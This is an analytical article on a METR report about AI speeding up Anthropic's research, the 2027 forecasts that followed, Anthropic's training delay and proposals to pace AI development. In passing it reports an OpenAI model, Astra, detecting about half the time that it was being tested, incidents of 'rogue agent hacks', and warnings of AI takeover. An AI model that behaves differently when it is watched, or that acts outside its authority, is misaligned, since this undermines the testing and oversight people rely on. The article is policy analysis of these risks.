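METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public, and it took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap", and that the information was also commercially sensitive. In his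 statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for withholding details. If it has found a way to double the speed of AI research, publishing the method could make every laboratory faster. But because the laboratories are competing, people can't see the evidence they need to judge how close AGI is. METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

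That makes METR's independence important. Mother Jones reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to see anything, and Anthropic offered one of the report's authors a job during the project. The author declined, and METR has since changed its rules so that anyone who receives such an offer must step aside. A government could avoid part of the problem by reading the full report in confidence. In an earlier post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz repeated the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should order Anthropic to hand it over.

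Anthropic had already said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this simpler account with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic's best estimate was a speedup of just under two times. It thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but that more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

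The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 matters mainly because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model apply only to AI that could fit roughly two years of progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the line for "dramatic acceleration" had been passed. Anthropic has an obvious reason to prefer the lower estimate, since it measures its own speed in private and has promised the public more caution above a certain number.

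### How a 1.7-fold speed-up became a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which had last revised its dates in August, published another update on November 10. This time it mainly forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues first separated AI's contribution from the other causes of Anthropic's speedup, and estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One simple way to reach that figure is to credit AI with 80% of the 0.9 gain in the 1.9-fold pace, which adds 0.72 and gives a pace of about 1.7.

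Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold requires making each researcher much more than 1.7 times as productive. Suppose half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods, as in the trends Aschenbrenner used. If AI helps only with the methods, work on them has to go 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast. Researchers' productivity would have to rise even more, because they also have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

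The group's forecasting model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions, such as how much AI helps researchers. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest in the group, fewer than 4% of these futures had AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. The group kept only the futures that matched this result, and half of them reached an SAR by February 2027.

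That date moved later when the group also required AI to have sped up progress by 1.2 times in May. Many of the remaining futures had been growing even faster than that, and the new condition removed them. The group compared the results with simpler calculations:

| What continues | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's judgment about which experiments to run improves at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
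| AI takes over more of Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Each further point on the capability index adds more research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Software improvements alone are enough for runaway progress (a simple model by Tom Davidson) | Some time in 2027 |
| The productivity gains that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The first row has two dates because the result depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The date in the third row depends on how much AI was already helping a year earlier. Most of these calculations leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, so their dates could be too late. Davidson's calculation includes it, but assumes that runaway progress is possible without any more chips.

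All the authors now thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline of the group, had given an SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Several of the six methods use data from the same company, so their agreement on roughly the same year is weaker confirmation than six independent results would be. The forecasters name METR's report as their biggest single reason for changing their minds, and their forecast is most sensitive to the figure METR was least sure of. If Anthropic's real speed-up were 1.3, at the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.24. Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year, so that result would give him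 little reason to revise his forecast.

Keeping only the simulated futures that match is a standard way to update a model, but it works best when the result was fairly likely under the model. When more than 96% of the futures don't match, the model itself may be wrong, and the rest may match for bad reasons. The authors looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. They had hurried to publish because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned that the modeling might contain errors.

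### Other forecasters move

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who now sits on OpenAI's board, said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones. He was speaking for himself. His warning can't be compared directly with a median date for AGI, because it concerns a disaster rather than the arrival of AGI and he gave no percentage.

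Christiano also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that progress was on course to become very rapid very soon and that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. He wanted developers to pause until they were much better at aligning AI and keeping it secure. Patel had also revised his forecast, to superintelligence by 2030. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers both revisions and the AI Futures Project's.

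These people's views are not independent, because they read the same METR report and mostly know one another, and Cotra and Christiano are married. Mother Jones notes that even the people most worried about AI taking over usually still think the extreme dangers are a few years away rather than a few months.

### Reasons to doubt 2027

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought some people had gone too far. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and worried that people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Small changes in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot. If nobody slowed down and there was still nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028, he would be surprised but not shocked.

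He also thought METR's report should not have changed many minds, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 before METR added data from newer models. On this view, some forecasters who made large revisions in November were correcting earlier mistakes all at once. If they had taken the companies' statements seriously, they would have revised their forecasts gradually over the year.

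Naam's more concrete reason for doubt is that tests usually cover tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. Extrapolating METR's trend from index scores gives tasks 41 times as long as those that Google's staff could hand to AI with an 80% success rate, an even larger gap than at OpenAI. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks more than 100-fold.

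METR's figure of 1.9 comes from an index of such test scores, so Naam's figures make it less reliable to calculate straight from index points to automated research. They don't show that Anthropic's progress was slower than METR thought, and he used little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI.

Mother Jones describes other critics who take AI's abilities and dangers seriously but doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. The gains of the last few years came with huge increases in money and computing power, and those increases may not continue. AI that gets better at AI research might not be enough to cause an explosion.

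The doubt about money is a stronger objection to later dates than to 2027, since METR expected no shortage of computing power in the next 12 months. The other doubt is a better objection to the 2027 forecast, because choosing which research to do has no quick test of success. If AI keeps improving mainly at tasks with checkable answers, Anthropic could keep scoring well on its index while human decisions still limit the pace of research.

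None of this rules out AGI arriving in 2027, but it makes large disagreement about the date reasonable. A government deciding what to do in December 2026 could not wait for forecasters to agree.

### What Anthropic decided on November 30

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company wanted to better protect the new model against theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if that work wasn't good enough by January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. As an experiment, it promised that for the first 14 days after training any new frontier model, it would not use that model to make future models more capable.

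Companies had stopped some training before. In August, OpenAI paused work on its Astra model after finding that it might pose critical cybersecurity risks (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Both companies were responding to an incident or a possible danger, whereas Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November delay.

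The pause at OpenAI also shows that a few weeks can resolve very little. Testers found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez also notes that since 2025 OpenAI's rules have let it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

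Anthropic told investors about its delay in a document filed on October 26, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. That was ten days before METR's report, so the November forecasts came too late to have led to the delay. But Anthropic had the data behind the report, so it may have acted on the same evidence earlier. The filing also makes the delay more believable, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, though outsiders still cannot check the original date.

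Anthropic's stock, which had begun trading on November 19, rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy it that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. But the six-week delay did not visibly frighten investors.

In the same essay, Amodei outlined a law for every frontier developer. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, permanent access for evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The government could stop a company from training, releasing or internally using a dangerous model. This would close a gap in his June proposal, which would have let a company keep using a model blocked from release to build the next one.

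Until such a law exists, Anthropic polices itself. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and that the company decides which work qualifies.

### How six weeks can shrink to three days

Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The main reason it is so small is that Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. In outline:

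1. Anthropic's researchers spend the six weeks looking for better methods and running experiments, with help from the AI they already have.
2. When pretraining starts in January, they can use what they have learned since November. The new model arrives later but should be better than the one they would have started earlier.
3. For about six weeks, researchers have to make do with the old model when they would otherwise have had the new one. Anthropic mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given them.

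Suppose the new model makes research 6% faster than the old one (an invented figure). Six weeks without it would then set research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. If the new model made research 30% faster, the setback would be nearly two weeks.

The reasoning fails if the delayed model is itself the first dangerous one, because the danger could then arrive almost six weeks later, minus whatever time the better methods save. Lifland's median covers many possible futures, and in most of them the first dangerous model comes after the delayed one. The estimate also covers only time, and the delay may do more good than a few days' wait would suggest if Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its next model from theft.

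Amodei and Lifland can therefore both be right. Six weeks is a large part of a commercial lead of a few months, but it makes little difference to how soon somebody builds dangerous AI.

Rules that slow the research itself have a larger effect:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Each new model waits 14 days before helping to improve later ones | 2 weeks until an SAR, 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
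| The same wait lasts 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until an SAR, 3.5 to 5 months until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| At most 15% of computing power goes to making AI more capable | About a year until research runs away |

A 14-day wait is shorter than a six-week delay, but it recurs with every new model. It also keeps researchers from using the best model when it would help them most. Amodei wants Congress to require the 60-to-90-day version, which a government agency could lengthen. Lifland's estimate assumes the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which he calls generous.

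Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude will reach a critical level six generations after AI begins to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days total at most 12 weeks, and research continues during each wait. He had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to about 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, he thought 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

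The last row of the table comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In its example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. Under a 15% cap, the company would have to move roughly three quarters of the computing power it uses for capabilities to other uses, such as safety research or more service for customers. It could therefore slow down without leaving its chips idle, and could even earn more from customers.

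To make the cap enforceable, Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. Sorting the jobs would be the hard part, because an experiment meant to make a model more honest may also make it more useful, and companies would have a reason to label it as safety work. Larsen and Dean would count any job that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety.

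People at one small group produced all these figures with a model that had badly underestimated AI's speed-up in November. The ranking of the measures is more reliable than the exact number of days. A rule that reduces research every day should delay AI more than one that postpones a single training run.

### What changes if others slow down too

Anthropic can delay its own models, but its rivals also affect when dangerous AI arrives. If a competitor is two months behind and keeps going, even a complete stop by Anthropic would delay the first dangerous system by at most two months. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18 and gave no sign of waiting for other developers.

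If all the leading American companies followed the same rule, the limit would be their lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A 15% cap for a year would use up that lead if Chinese companies continued at full speed. They might slow down too, since weaker American models would leave them less to copy and, as *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out, less to steal. They may already have less to copy. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new defenses cut the data Chinese companies can collect from its models by 90% to 99%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these defenses.

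Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about the American position. He argues that the country's most important advantage is its AI computing power, about nine times China's, and that a few months' lead in research matters less. As AI takes over research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so the United States should be able to speed up again quickly if China comes close. He adds that this could go wrong if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart, or if export controls failed.

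This argument makes a pause look safer for the United States, but it also gives China a reason to distrust one. If China expects the United States to restart with nine times the chips, it has little to gain from waiting unless the agreement also limits the restart.

An agreement that included China would remove the limit set by the American lead, and the AI Futures Project thinks such an agreement is necessary. In July it had proposed a joint slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

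Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He and Lifland disagree mostly about how long safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, American companies may be able to find much of that time by themselves, but if it takes ten years, they can't, however well they coordinate.

They agree, at least in principle, on talking to China. Amodei's September plan included an agreement with China, and in his November essay he praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents.
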